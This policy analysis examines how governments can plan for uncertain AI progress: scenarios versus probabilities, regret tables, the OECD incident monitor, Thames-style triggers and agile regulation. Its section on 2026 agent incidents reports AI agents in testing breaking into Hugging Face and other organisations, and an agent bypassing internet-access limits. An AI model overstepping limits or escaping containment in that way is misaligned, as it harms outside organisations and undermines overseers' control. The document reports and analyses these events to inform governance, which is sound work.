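Forecasters think scenarios without probabilities leave out what a government most needs. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, has spent decades measuring how often experts' predictions come true. In *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) describe a disagreement between scenario planners, who say there are too many possible futures to discuss anything but plausibility, and forecasters, who think they can estimate the odds. A ministry that can afford one large programme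 gets little help from a list of plausible futures, because "plausible" can mean a 2 per cent chance or a 60 per cent chance. In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2021) propose keeping the scenarios and estimating how likely each one is.

### What experiments on scenario planning have found

If scenarios improve decisions without probabilities, the forecasters' complaint is much weaker. Psychologists and management researchers have rarely tested this. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) found only three earlier experiments on whether scenarios change managers' judgement, all of them with students.

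Two of the three studies contradict each other. In a 1993 experiment with no control group, business students gave wider ranges for quantities such as their firm's market share after working with scenarios, which suggests that they had become less confident. In a 1996 experiment, psychology undergraduates forecast quantities such as world population and Chicago's murder rate 50 years ahead, and those who had read scenarios were more confident than a control group that had not.

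The third study, *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013), tested 252 graduate management students for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described as a gain or as a loss. For example, a retraining scheme that finds jobs for 70 workers in 100 sounds better than one that leaves 30 unemployed. Scenario planning reduced the bias, and it improved the quality of decisions more than traditional planning tools did. However, the students rated their own decisions, and people who have worked through an elaborate exercise may simply feel better about the result.

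Phadnis and colleagues then ran three tests with working professionals. American transport agencies wanted to know which roads, railways and ports to invest in over the next 30 years, and invited company owners, freight managers and planners to one-day workshops that used three or four scenarios. The experts judged the projects before reading any scenario, again after working through one, and finally after hearing how each group had judged them in its own scenario.

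At a seaport, the experts had changed 198 of 285 judgements by the end of the day, but their average confidence rose only from 81.1 to 81.4 per cent. At a federal agency, 27 experts chose one of four funding options for each of 13 kinds of infrastructure. The options ranged from a commitment to specific projects to a general allocation of money. The experts chose the least flexible option in 65 per cent of cases before the workshop and 50 per cent afterwards, while the share choosing the second most flexible option rose from 12 to 23 per cent.

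This is the best experimental support for the OECD's approach, since the experts moved towards options that leave room for later decisions, and did so without any probabilities. But there was no control group, because the agencies needed everybody's advice, and a day of talk with colleagues might have had the same effect without the scenarios. Unlike ministers, the experts also did not have to answer for their recommendations.

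Another result is less comfortable for the OECD, because experts' opinions of a 30-year investment seem to have depended partly on which scenario the organisers gave them. The organisers assigned the first scenario at random within each type of organisation, and at the seaport 288 of 404 judgements changed after that one scenario. Where a group had found a project useful in its scenario, 39 of the 62 changed judgements became more favourable to the project, and where it had found the project wasteful, 48 of 70 became less favourable. Part of this pattern is built in, because the same experts' votes defined "useful" and "wasteful". Experts who had been completely certain beforehand changed their minds about half as often as the others.

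Reading an opposite scenario doesn't necessarily undo this. In one study covered by Sinan Gönül's survey of the experiments, in *Forecasting* (2020), people saw an optimistic scenario followed by a pessimistic one, or the reverse, and the second scenario made them more confident in their first prediction. Gönül concludes that the benefits of scenarios for forecasting accuracy are "only circumstantial". *Polyscene* (2026), a paper on software that writes scenarios, calls the evidence that scenario planning counters bias "mixed".

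In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported that working through scenarios could make experts' probability estimates less coherent. He asked specialists to judge the chances of broad outcomes, such as whether Canada would hold together, and then to work through detailed stories of how each outcome might come about. Afterwards, many gave probabilities that added up to more than one, which cannot be right when exactly one of the outcomes must occur. Open-minded experts, who usually forecast better than their colleagues, inflated their probabilities most.

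Suppose a ministry official starts with a 10 per cent chance that AI progress stalls, 45 that it slows, 40 that it continues and 5 that it accelerates. She then reads a vivid scenario for each outcome, which makes all four easier to imagine, and raises her estimates to 25, 50, 45 and 20, a total of 140 per cent. If she scales them back to 100, her estimate for acceleration has risen from 5 per cent to about 14, although she has learned no new facts about AI.

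Leaving the numbers out does not prevent this effect and may hide it, because readers cannot add up the likelihoods of four scenarios that are each described only as "plausible". Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) describes anchoring, in which a first estimate pulls later ones towards it, as a problem for people who use probabilities as well as for people who use scenarios. A simple precaution would be to write down the odds before and after reading the scenarios, then ask what evidence explains the difference.

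### How well forecasters have done on AI

Probabilities help only if they are roughly right. Tetlock's research gives some reason for confidence about slow-moving matters. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) checked forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders against outcomes known by 2022. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. They also found that accuracy fell faster over time on the subjects where expertise gave no short-run advantage. Both subjects change slowly, which makes them easier to forecast than AI.

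The record is worse on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit to which Tetlock belongs, ran a forecasting tournament in 2022. Superforecasters (people with an outstanding record on shorter-range questions) gave an AI system a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

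One miss proves little, since an event with a 9 per cent chance should happen about one time in eleven. But the errors seem to lean in one direction. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) writes in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The institute has an interest in showing that forecasting works, so the admission carries some weight. A government that had taken such a panel's numbers at face value would have prepared too little for fast progress.

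A government can adjust for a known bias in the forecasts, though nobody can say how large the adjustment should be. For example, it could treat the panel's probability of rapid progress as a minimum and ask whether its policy would still make sense if the true chance were three times higher. The experts also forecast benchmark scores, and a panel that was too cautious about those could still be right about the economy if organisations adopt AI slowly.

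The scenario writers have no comparable record, because a scenario without a probability cannot be scored. By February 2026, AI systems had already passed the software figure that the OECD's stalled-progress scenario gave for 2030. If the OECD had given that scenario a 25 per cent chance, readers could now see that it had overrated the scenario, and by how much. Without a probability, the OECD can reply that it only called the scenario plausible.

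### Three policies against the four scenarios

Whether the lack of probabilities matters depends on the decision. Suppose a government is deciding how to support workers whose jobs AI may change. It can keep its present retraining courses, expand them in steps with a small trial of income insurance, or introduce income insurance for the whole workforce now. The invented figures below show each policy's net benefit by 2030 in each OECD scenario, in billions of euros.

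| Policy | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present courses | 13 | 9 | 5 | −20 |
| Expand in steps | 10 | 7 | 7 | −5 |
| Build insurance now | −14 | 2 | 9 | 18 |

A government can choose without probabilities by using regret, the difference between what a policy delivers in a scenario and what the best policy for that scenario would have delivered. If AI accelerates, insurance does best, with 18. Expanding in steps gets −5, so its regret is 23. The government then compares each policy's largest regret across the scenarios.

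| Policy | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present courses | 0 | 0 | 4 | 38 | 38 |
| Expand in steps | 3 | 2 | 2 | 23 | 23 |
| Build insurance now | 27 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 27 |

Expanding in steps has the smallest maximum regret, so the government chooses it without anyone estimating a probability. The OECD tends to recommend this kind of policy.

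Let p be the chance that AI accelerates, with the other three scenarios equally likely. Keeping the present courses is worth 9 on average if AI does not accelerate and −20 if it does, so its expected value is 9(1 − p) − 20p, or 9 − 29p. The expected value of expanding in steps is 8 − 13p, and that of building insurance now is −1 + 19p.

| Policy | Expected value if p is 5% | Expected value if p is 30% |
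|---|---|---|
| Keep the present courses | 7.55 | 0.3 |
| Expand in steps | 7.35 | 4.1 |
| Build insurance now | −0.05 | 4.7 |

If p is 5 per cent, the government should keep the courses it has, and if p is 30 per cent, it should build the insurance. Expanding in steps, the policy with the smallest maximum regret, is best on average when p is between 6.25 and about 28 per cent. It is therefore not the best choice at either 5 or 30 per cent, the values the government might hear from a sceptic and an enthusiast.

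Here the government only needs to know whether the chance is below about 6 per cent, above about 28 per cent, or in between. Analysts at RAND use a similar approach to deep uncertainty, asking how probable a future would have to be before a different policy became better. If estimates range from 2 to 60 per cent, as they easily might for AI, probabilities cannot determine the choice, and it is reasonable to choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret.

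That rule depends heavily on the list of scenarios. If the government drops stalled progress as out of date, the largest regret of building insurance falls from 27 to 7, and insurance becomes the clear choice. Dropping a scenario has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, while any scenario that stays on the list counts in full, however unlikely it is. Dropping the stall also lowers the point at which insurance has the highest expected value from 28 per cent to about 6. The odds of a stall therefore matter about as much as the odds of an acceleration, although most of the public argument is about acceleration.

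### How Britain and the Centre for Future Generations built their scenarios

Two other sets of AI scenarios have no probabilities attached, but choosing which scenarios to include still involved considerable judgement about likelihood. Both come from morphological analysis, which means listing the uncertain factors, combining their possible values, and discarding combinations that make no sense.

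| | Government Office for Science | Centre for Future Generations |
|---|---|---|
| Factors | Five in 2023, six in 2026 | 25, cut to nine |
| Possible combinations | 32 from the 2023 factors | 512 |
| How they cut the list | Removed incoherent combinations to leave 13, then experts voted for five | Removed implausible or irrelevant combinations, then grouped the rest |
| Result | Five scenarios | Five scenarios with two endings each |
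| Outside advice | More than 70 experts in 2023; reviewers in 2026 included Google DeepMind's Shane Legg | 20 experts, none with direct industry ties |
| Evidence up to | 2026 | April 2025 |

The British office wants departments to share one baseline, so its scenarios leave out anything the British government might do. It groups them by the speed of AI progress, which slows in two, continues in two and takes off in one. Scenarios in the same group differ in who controls the technology and who gains from it. In Augmented Growth, for example, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but people stay involved and many new jobs appear. In Transformation Economy, AI is equally capable, but it displaces large numbers of office workers and the profits go abroad.

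Officials can use the five scenarios in three exercises. They can work backwards from a future they want (back-casting), stress-test a policy by running it through all five scenarios to find where it fails, or add a shock, such as a breakdown of the checks that governments and laboratories have agreed on. The office also suggests that teams decide what they would measure to find out which future was arriving.

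The Centre for Future Generations sorts its scenarios by whether AI research automates itself and progress speeds up, and by whether one developer dominates. It wrote each scenario year by year, with stated assumptions and two possible endings. In Plateau, progress levels off, leading either to a calm period of cheap and useful tools or to a wave of automated hacking after somebody removes the safeguards from a freely available model. The branching is useful because it lets policymakers see which decision came before the bad ending. The centre asks governments to stress-test policies against the range of scenarios and keep the policies that hold up.

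Both sets include judgements about likelihood. The British office expects the market for the most advanced AI to remain "highly concentrated" up to 2030, but many companies and countries compete at the front in its Open Frontier scenario. It evidently considers that scenario one of the less likely futures. In *The future of AI*, the Centre for Future Generations calls futures in which AI causes no disruption "unlikely". It also left out the combination of powerful open models and no large-scale misuse, and explains in its account of the method that it did so on grounds of policy relevance rather than low probability. That is a fair way to keep a list short, but a reader who knows only the published scenarios may conclude that open models nearly always end in misuse.

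A clearer example in the centre's figures is RE-Bench, METR's test of machine-learning research tasks, where a score of 1 matches a strong solution by human experts. The centre's fastest scenario, Take-off, had a score of 1.21 for the end of 2025. That was also the median prediction on Metaculus, a website where people make and score forecasts. A policymaker who read the five scenarios side by side would therefore have mistaken the median prediction for an extreme outcome.

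Britain's Department of Health and Social Care then adapted the official scenarios for its own planning. It dropped two of the five, both futures in which progress slows, and treated advanced AI as given because it thought the real question was how the health service would use the technology. This may be sensible for hospitals, but the office had presented all five as plausible futures for every department, and dropping two has the same effect as crossing off the stall in the worked example.

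The three sets of scenarios are not independent either. Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, advised on the other two, so a government should not count similarities among them as three separate confirmations.

### Forecasting the questions inside a scenario

Scoblic and Tetlock answer the technical objection by assigning probabilities to smaller events that a scenario implies. Mechanical Dolphin's *The Only Winning Move* (2020), an interview with Scoblic, explains that they draw groups of testable questions, which they call "question clusters", from a scenario. People can agree on whether a named laboratory has trained a new model without human researchers, or whether unemployment among office workers has passed 8 per cent, but nobody can say whether "AI accelerates" has come true.

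Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman's *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, from RAND and Metaculus, turns this into a procedure with five steps:

1. Agree on the topic, the time span and who will use the result.
2. Write scenarios, break them into drivers and early signals, and turn the signals into questions with a definite answer.
3. Arrange the questions on a map by the drivers they belong to, and rank them.
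4. Collect forecasts, feed them back into the scenarios, and rethink a scenario when an answer comes as a surprise.
5. Brief policymakers in time for their planning cycle, and start again.

The paper chooses questions by the value of information, or how much an answer could change the decision. In the worked example, a question that might move the chance of acceleration from 10 per cent to 20 is not worth much, because the government would expand in steps either way. A question that might move it from 20 per cent to 35 could be worth a great deal.

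Combining scenarios with forecasts is presented as an exploratory approach, and there is no evidence yet that it leads to better decisions than scenarios alone. It also has a weakness for AI, because questions with definite answers tend to be about benchmarks and company announcements, which are easy to check, while a labour ministry cares about things that are hard to define. A good forecast of the wrong quantity could mislead the ministry more than calling a scenario plausible would.

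The OECD could try the method with little extra work, because its foresight unit already writes scenarios and runs forecasting exercises. It would not have to assign a probability to any of the four scenarios. For example, it could publish twenty questions whose answers would differ between the slowing and continuing scenarios, ask the same experts for their probabilities every six months, and keep the old answers public.

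## Whether warning signals lead to action

A government that has prepared for several possible futures still has to detect which one is developing and act on it. The OECD has focused mostly on detection. It counts press reports of AI accidents every day, has designed a common form for reporting accidents, and has published a seven-step method for handling new national risks. It has been much less specific about who must act on a warning about AI, and by when.

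### What the AI Incidents Monitor counts

The OECD launched its AI Incidents Monitor in November 2023. It separates incidents, in which an AI system has led to harm, from hazards, in which a system plausibly could. If a hospital's software recommends ten times the right dose, that is a hazard when a pharmacist catches the error and an incident when a patient takes the dose and falls ill. Both definitions cover the development of AI as well as its use, so an accident during a laboratory test counts.

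All the data come from the news. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into events. Language models do most of the rest:

1. The Monitor retrieves events tagged with AI topics such as facial recognition or self-driving cars, about 1,000 a day.
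2. A small model discards those that look irrelevant. A larger one sorts the remainder into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, using a summary of each.
3. The models then classify every article separately, and the most common label wins. If two of three articles describe a hazard, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard.
4. Another model writes the title, summary, type of harm and severity from three articles by different outlets.
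5. The Monitor finds the ten most similar events already on file, and a model decides whether the new one belongs with any of them.

This is quick, since the Monitor processes events from one to four days earlier. The OECD does not independently verify the articles.

The Monitor counts incidents that newspapers report, which Perset and colleagues accept most likely makes its information incomplete and possibly unrepresentative. A self-driving car that hits a cyclist will make the news, but a benefits office whose software wrongly stops two hundred payments may not. People outside a company may never hear of an accident in its laboratory. The count can also rise because more journalists have become interested in AI.

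The counting also introduces errors. The OECD warns that articles published more than four days after an event are likely to be counted as a separate event, so a scandal that returns to the news with each court hearing may be counted several times. The OECD also changed its classification software in November 2024 and then had to relabel the older records to match. Its description of the method puts the daily total at about 10 incidents and hazards in one place and 30 in another.

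The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* groups the reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. Shares correct for the general growth of interest in AI, but they can mislead. If cyberattacks accounted for 100 of 1,000 reports one year and 150 of 3,000 the next, their share would halve even though the number of reports about them rose by 50%.

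The OECD also presents the Monitor as a way to find weak signals. In practice, these are what the Monitor labels "future threats", hazards that could turn into incidents. A hazard that a leading newspaper has already reported is hardly an early sign, though near misses are still worth recording, and airlines have learned a great deal from theirs. An odd result in a test log or an engineer's private worry would come earlier, but these almost never reach a newspaper. Perset and colleagues also acknowledge that it can be hard to connect this kind of monitoring to existing AI governance, and without that connection a warning has no effect.

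### A common form for reporting incidents

Since news reports miss so much, the OECD designed a form that anyone could fill in. For *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) collected 88 possible questions from four existing systems, including the OECD's portal for product recalls and an independent database of AI incidents, and kept 29. Ten of these appeared in at least three of the four systems, and the other 19 filled gaps. They want countries to agree on a form before each builds its own, because aligning the systems afterwards would be expensive.

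Only seven of the 29 questions are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system was involved, who is reporting, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The date, the country, the name of the AI system and the organisation that built it are optional. This makes reporting easier, and someone misled by a chatbot may not know which company's model was behind it. However, if reports leave out the system's name, readers cannot tell that one product is failing in several countries, which is the kind of pattern an international database should reveal. Countries can make more of the questions mandatory.

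The form grades severity from hazard through serious incident to disaster, but no grade requires anyone to act. Perset and colleagues say they give no guidelines on preventive or corrective action, and they only encourage national authorities to test the form. In December 2026, two years after governments in the Global Partnership on AI approved the form, the OECD's description of the Monitor still listed direct submissions as under development.

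### From a list of risks to a budget

The OECD's method for national risks of every kind, from pandemics to industrial accidents, is meant to link warnings more closely to decisions. The Strategic Foresight Unit helped the OECD's High Level Risk Forum to develop it, according to the OECD's *Anticipating and managing emerging global transformations*. It applies to emerging critical risks, which are either new or changing, cross borders, and could seriously disrupt a country. A government works through seven steps:

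1. identify such risks early;
2. assess them and share the information;
3. check how ready the responsible bodies are, and where the gaps lie;
4. develop recommendations and rank them;
5. test the preparations in exercises;
6. write strategic plans that can change;
7. carry out the recommendations through the ordinary strategy, policy and budget.

The OECD's *Implementing the Framework on Management of Emerging Critical Risks* compares four countries' practices with these steps, using documents, a questionnaire and interviews with officials.

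| Country | How it finds new risks | What happens to the recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | Units in several ministries monitor global data, and one authority merges their assessments | The cabinet approves the merged assessment, which legally binds every ministry |
| Korea | A dedicated centre analyses data, and a committee meets twice a year | Agencies get a follow-up letter every six months but need not comply |
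| Ireland | Two separate national risk assessments, with public consultation in both | Each lead department looks after its own risks, and nobody can audit it from outside |
| United States | Each part of the Department of Homeland Security uses its own methods | Some reach policy if leaders take an interest, but no direct process leads to the budget |

All four countries can find risks, but they differ greatly in how they act on them. Korea's optional letters have guided some changes to regulation, so a warning can have an effect without legal force. Even Israel has trouble backing recommendations with funding and plans. The evidence is thin, because the researchers relied heavily on what officials told them and did not measure whether the countries handled later crises better.

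The same study cites the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures as an example of good practice, but only in identifying risks. In 2023 the group's members rated possible AI risks by importance and by how far governments could act on them, which led to the list of ten priorities. Polchar's OECD working paper on identifying emerging critical risks also concentrates on the early steps, with methods such as patent analysis and crowd forecasting. The OECD therefore gives governments plenty of help in spotting AI risks, but its guidance on acting on them is limited to a general instruction to put them into the budget.

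### Signposts, triggers and lead times

Planners in other fields have worked out in more detail how a warning becomes a decision. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. The planner lists the assumptions a plan depends on and picks out those that could fail during the plan's lifetime. For each of these, the planner chooses a signpost, an indicator that the assumption is failing. The planner then chooses actions to help the assumption hold and others to prepare for its failure. For example, an island café's lease might assume that the ferry will keep running. A good signpost would be the council's call for tenders to build a bridge. The owners could campaign against the bridge and ask for a clause that lets them end the lease early.

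*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), by the Dutch water researcher Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues, deals with timing, using the Rhine delta as its case. Every measure eventually stops meeting its goal. A dike, for example, is high enough only up to a certain water level. Planners draw the possible measures as lines on a kind of metro map, with stations where a government can change from one to another. If the sea rises fast, the dike reaches its limit sooner, but the limit is the same water level in every scenario, so planners who disagree about how fast the sea will rise can still agree on the level at which to change measures.

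The trigger, the value at which the agreed decision is due, has to come before the limit because the next measure takes time to prepare. Suppose a country's commercial courts can handle 400 disputes a month over orders placed by software agents. They now get 50, the number doubles every six months, and appointing and training more judges takes a year. The caseload would double twice in that year, so the government must decide to add judges by the time the courts get 100 cases a month. If the number doubled every three months, it would double four times in the year, and the trigger would be 25 cases a month, so the government would already be late with the courts getting 50.

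The trigger for action depends as much on how long the response takes to prepare as on the danger. A ministry that can double its capacity in a month can wait for more evidence.

### The Thames flood plan

London has worked with such a plan since 2012. The Thames Barrier, a line of movable gates across the river at Woolwich, closes when a storm tide threatens the city. Ordinary high tides pass through it and stay within the river walls upstream. As the sea rises, more ordinary tides will be high enough to spill over those walls, so the Barrier will have to close more often. Frequent closures leave less time for maintenance and make the gates less reliable, so the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, set a limit of 50 closures a year on average.

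The agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the walls, closures of the Barrier and public attitudes to flooding. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 Plan* (2014) describes them as "triggers for change". Staff check them every five years and update the whole plan every ten, according to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*. The main decisions look like this:

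| What the agency measures | Limit | Agreed response | Date it expects to need the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closures of the Barrier | 50 a year on average | Raise some walls upstream by about 50 cm | 2050 |
| Height of a storm tide with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year | More than some walls downstream can hold back | Raise those walls by 30 to 60 cm | 2040 |
| Height of the same storm tide | More than the Barrier can hold back | Upgrade or replace the Barrier | 2070 |

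The required heights are fixed, and only the dates change. The original plan called for raising the walls upstream by 2065. The main reason to expect an earlier date was faster projected sea-level rise, along with a higher starting level for ordinary spring tides. The agency has since brought the date forward to 2050, without having to reopen the argument about whether London needs higher walls.

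Reeder and Ranger explain in *How do you adapt in an uncertain world?* that the planners first worked out what would make the existing defences fail, then turned to climate projections. During the project, scientists cut their estimate of the worst plausible rise in extreme water levels by 2100 from 4.2 metres to 2.7, but the near-term advice did not change. The planners also considered one huge investment at the start, but rejected it as expensive, damaging to the environment and likely to be a waste of money if the water rose slowly.

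Flood defences take so long to build that the Environment Agency must decide what to do about the Thames Barrier decades before it becomes inadequate. Planning and building the present defences took about 30 years after the 1953 flood, according to *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (2008). The agency has seven options and originally planned to choose one by 2050. It has moved that deadline to 2040 to leave enough time for planning and approval, according to its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. Until it chooses, it needs rights to the land for every option, including sites for a new barrier, according to its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*.

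Even this may be too slow. In *Before the flood*, the critic Cloke objects to a "wait-and-see attitude" and points out that the Thames Barrier opened 31 years after the 1953 flood. If its successor took as long from 2040, it would open in 2071, a year late.

The plan has named owners, but not all of them answer to the Environment Agency. Landowners and other organisations maintain 88 per cent of the estuary's roughly 3,000 fixed defences. An 1879 Act allows the agency to maintain a neglected wall in London and charge its owner, but further down the estuary it has no express power to enforce maintenance, according to the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021).

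### Do the OECD's AI indicators have triggers?

A warning system like the one for the Thames needs a threshold that triggers a decision, someone who must make that decision, and a date for making it. Most of the OECD's tools for monitoring AI have none of these, and no tool has all three.

| Tool | What it shows | Value that calls for a decision | Who must decide | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
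| AI Incidents Monitor | Press reports of harm and near misses | None | Nobody | No date |
| Common reporting form | Details and severity of one event | None | Left to each country | No date |
| AI Capability Indicators | Nine abilities, each on a five-level scale | None | Nobody | No date |
| Critical risks framework | Steps for handling any new risk | Left to each country | Left to each country | Left to each country |
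| Thames plan | Ten indicators, including sea level and Barrier closures | Such as 50 closures a year on average | The Environment Agency and its partners | 2040 for the Barrier |

The OECD can't order member countries to act, so it would be unfair to expect it to set binding triggers. It could still publish worked examples, as it does for many other policies. One could suggest what a labour ministry should decide once AI reaches level 4 on the language scale and estimate how long retraining programmes take to set up, and countries could then debate the figures.

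The OECD would also need to measure more often than the Thames plan does. The sea at Southend rose by about 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018, so a check every five years misses little. The length of software tasks AI can complete has recently doubled in about 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double more than sixteen times between checks.

### The agent incidents of 2026

An incident in July 2026 showed what happens when a warning arrives and nobody has agreed how to respond. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, which investigated independently, reported in August that about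 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

Other warnings had come earlier. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The public learned of these breaches only after the attack on Hugging Face. Earlier disclosure might have led other developers to check whether their own tests were properly contained.

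| Event | Date in 2026 | Days after the Hugging Face attack ended |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face discloses the attack | 16 July | 3 |
| OpenAI traces it to its own agents | 20 July | 7 |
| OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | 18 August | 36 |
| OpenAI and METR publish their findings | 26 August | 44 |
| The United States announces an AI incident channel with China | 25 September | 74 |
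| Six companies sign the White House accord | 29 September | 78 |

Developers took most of the action. OpenAI's first pause covered training that prepares models for release, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026). Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its models and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September an OpenAI agent bypassed limits on its internet access during training. Within five days the company announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported, although the Associated Press linked that pause to agents that probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after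 internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

OpenAI seems to have learned to react faster, though it may have begun the first pause before announcing it. Its only fixed rule in this area concerned a model's capabilities. On 1 September it declared that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own framework, and it gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities. This if-then commitment worked roughly as intended, although OpenAI set the level, ran the tests and chose the response.

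Governments moved more slowly and committed to less. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach in September. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating several AI companies. Axios reports in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the disclosure did not prompt it. The channel with China is for exchanging information about AI incidents. The White House accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

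The OECD's own tools gave it few ways to respond. The press covered the attack widely, so the Monitor should have picked it up within days. The reporting form includes suitable questions, about how independently an AI system was acting and whether several systems were interacting. But Hugging Face could not have submitted the form to the Monitor, which was not yet taking direct reports, and no published OECD procedure sets out when an incident should bring member countries together. The OECD cannot inspect laboratories, so its options were limited in any case. Still, it could have arranged for such an incident to trigger a meeting of its working party on AI governance automatically, at almost no cost.

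### How a fixed trigger can go wrong

Officials have good reasons to avoid automatic triggers. The Thames Barrier closed 50 times between mid-2013 and mid-2014, reaching the plan's limit. A rule based on a single year's closures would have triggered work to raise the walls. But that winter was exceptional. No later year up to 2020 had more than ten closures, and the agency has found no statistically significant increase. Using an average avoids such false alarms but delays detection of a real change.

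AI indicators are noisier than this. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours, so it could not have shown whether the model had passed a trigger of 40 hours. The Monitor has a more basic problem, because the OECD has published two averages for it, 10 and 30 incidents and hazards a day. A government that had promised to act at 20 could not tell whether it had to.

People can game a trigger. A developer that wants to stay below a threshold can choose easier tests, test less often, or describe a serious incident as a minor one. If the trigger is a count of reported incidents, a company that reports everything looks more dangerous than one that hides its accidents. The company that would have to stop should therefore not be the one that does the measuring. A trigger can also measure the wrong thing. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, would not have crossed a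 threshold for AI's effect on jobs.

These objections are strong against a rule that automatically starts an expensive measure, but much weaker against one that only forces somebody to decide. The 2040 date in the Thames plan requires the agency to choose a barrier for London but does not determine which one. A false alarm under such a rule leads only to a few meetings and a report.

California's law on advanced AI and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act both give developers a deadline for reporting certain serious incidents, but neither requires a government to decide anything by a fixed date. A country could require developers to report within five days whenever an AI system under test entered an outside organisation's systems without permission. A named minister would then have 30 days to tell parliament whether such tests could continue, and on what conditions. If the five days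 had run from 20 July, when OpenAI traced the attack to its agents, the minister's answer would have been due on 24 August, six days after OpenAI announced its own pause. But the decision would have been public, and it could have covered Anthropic's tests as well as OpenAI's.

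## Whether adjustable rules keep pace with AI

A government that acts on a warning usually has to change a rule, and rules tend to change slowly. The OECD calls this the "pacing problem" in a background note. In October 2021 ministers adopted the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council for Agile Regulatory Governance to Harness Innovation* (2021), which advises governments on how to write rules they can revise sooner.

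### What the OECD asks regulators to do

Most governments assess a rule's likely effects once, before they adopt it. The OECD wants them to repeat the assessment with better data each time, and to consult citizens and small firms from the start. For example, a ministry that required companies to log what their AI buying agents do would check after some months whether the logs had helped settle any disputes, and change the format if they had not.

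Like the 2024 Framework, the Recommendation favours outcome-based rules. The evidence for this approach is thin. *Regulating for the future*, a chapter of the OECD's 2025 review of members' regulation, notes that outcome-based rules are most common where officials can easily set and monitor targets such as cost or reliability, and that their effectiveness for digital technologies needs more research.

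Under the Recommendation, standards and codes of conduct may replace or complement law, provided that governments can monitor the results. Monitoring matters because companies can leave a voluntary code, as X, formerly Twitter, did when it withdrew from the European Union's code on disinformation in May 2023. The OECD concludes that industry-led rules can respond faster to new technology but have at times left the public poorly protected. It also sees a problem with governing AI mainly through codes when other technologies are under much stricter law, according to MLex's *AI regulation could hold back other technologies, OECD warns* (2025). Synthetic biology is one such technology, and researchers who use AI in it may be caught between the two systems.

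The remaining advice is to run supervised experiments and to make regulators work together. A tool that ranks job applicants may concern a labour inspectorate, a data protection authority and an equality body, and each may assume that another is dealing with it.

The preamble acknowledges that flexible rules give officials more discretion and lead to more case-by-case decisions. A large company with a legal department will probably benefit more from such decisions than a small one. The Recommendation also sets no target for how quickly governments should revise rules. Its own reporting schedule is slow. The OECD's Regulatory Policy Committee had to report on it within five years, by October 2026, and after that only has to do so once a decade. But the committee can update the accompanying *Practical Guidance on Agile Regulatory Governance to Harness Innovation* at any time.

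### How far members have followed it

The OECD's *Regulatory Policy Outlook* (2025) reports on members' practice, using a survey of all 38 members and the European Union as of January 2024. *Simplifying for Success* (2025), a position paper from Business at OECD, which represents employers at the organisation, includes further figures from the *Outlook*.

| Practice | Share of OECD members |
|---|---|
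| Must consider agile and flexible options when making rules | 41 per cent |
| Have adapted impact assessments to questions about innovation | About a third |
| Use data-driven methods to monitor what laws do | About a third |
| Must systematically evaluate rules after adopting them | Less than a third |
| Let regulators base enforcement on risk | Less than half |

The low level of evaluation is the most damaging, because a government that never checks a rule has no reason to revise it. The OECD calls this "regulate-and-forget" and has reported the same weakness in several editions of its review. Some members do better. Swiss officials must assess how a new rule affects innovation and are asked to consider expiry dates and trials. New Zealand expects its ministries to maintain whole systems of rules and encourages them to combine small fixes into a single bill.

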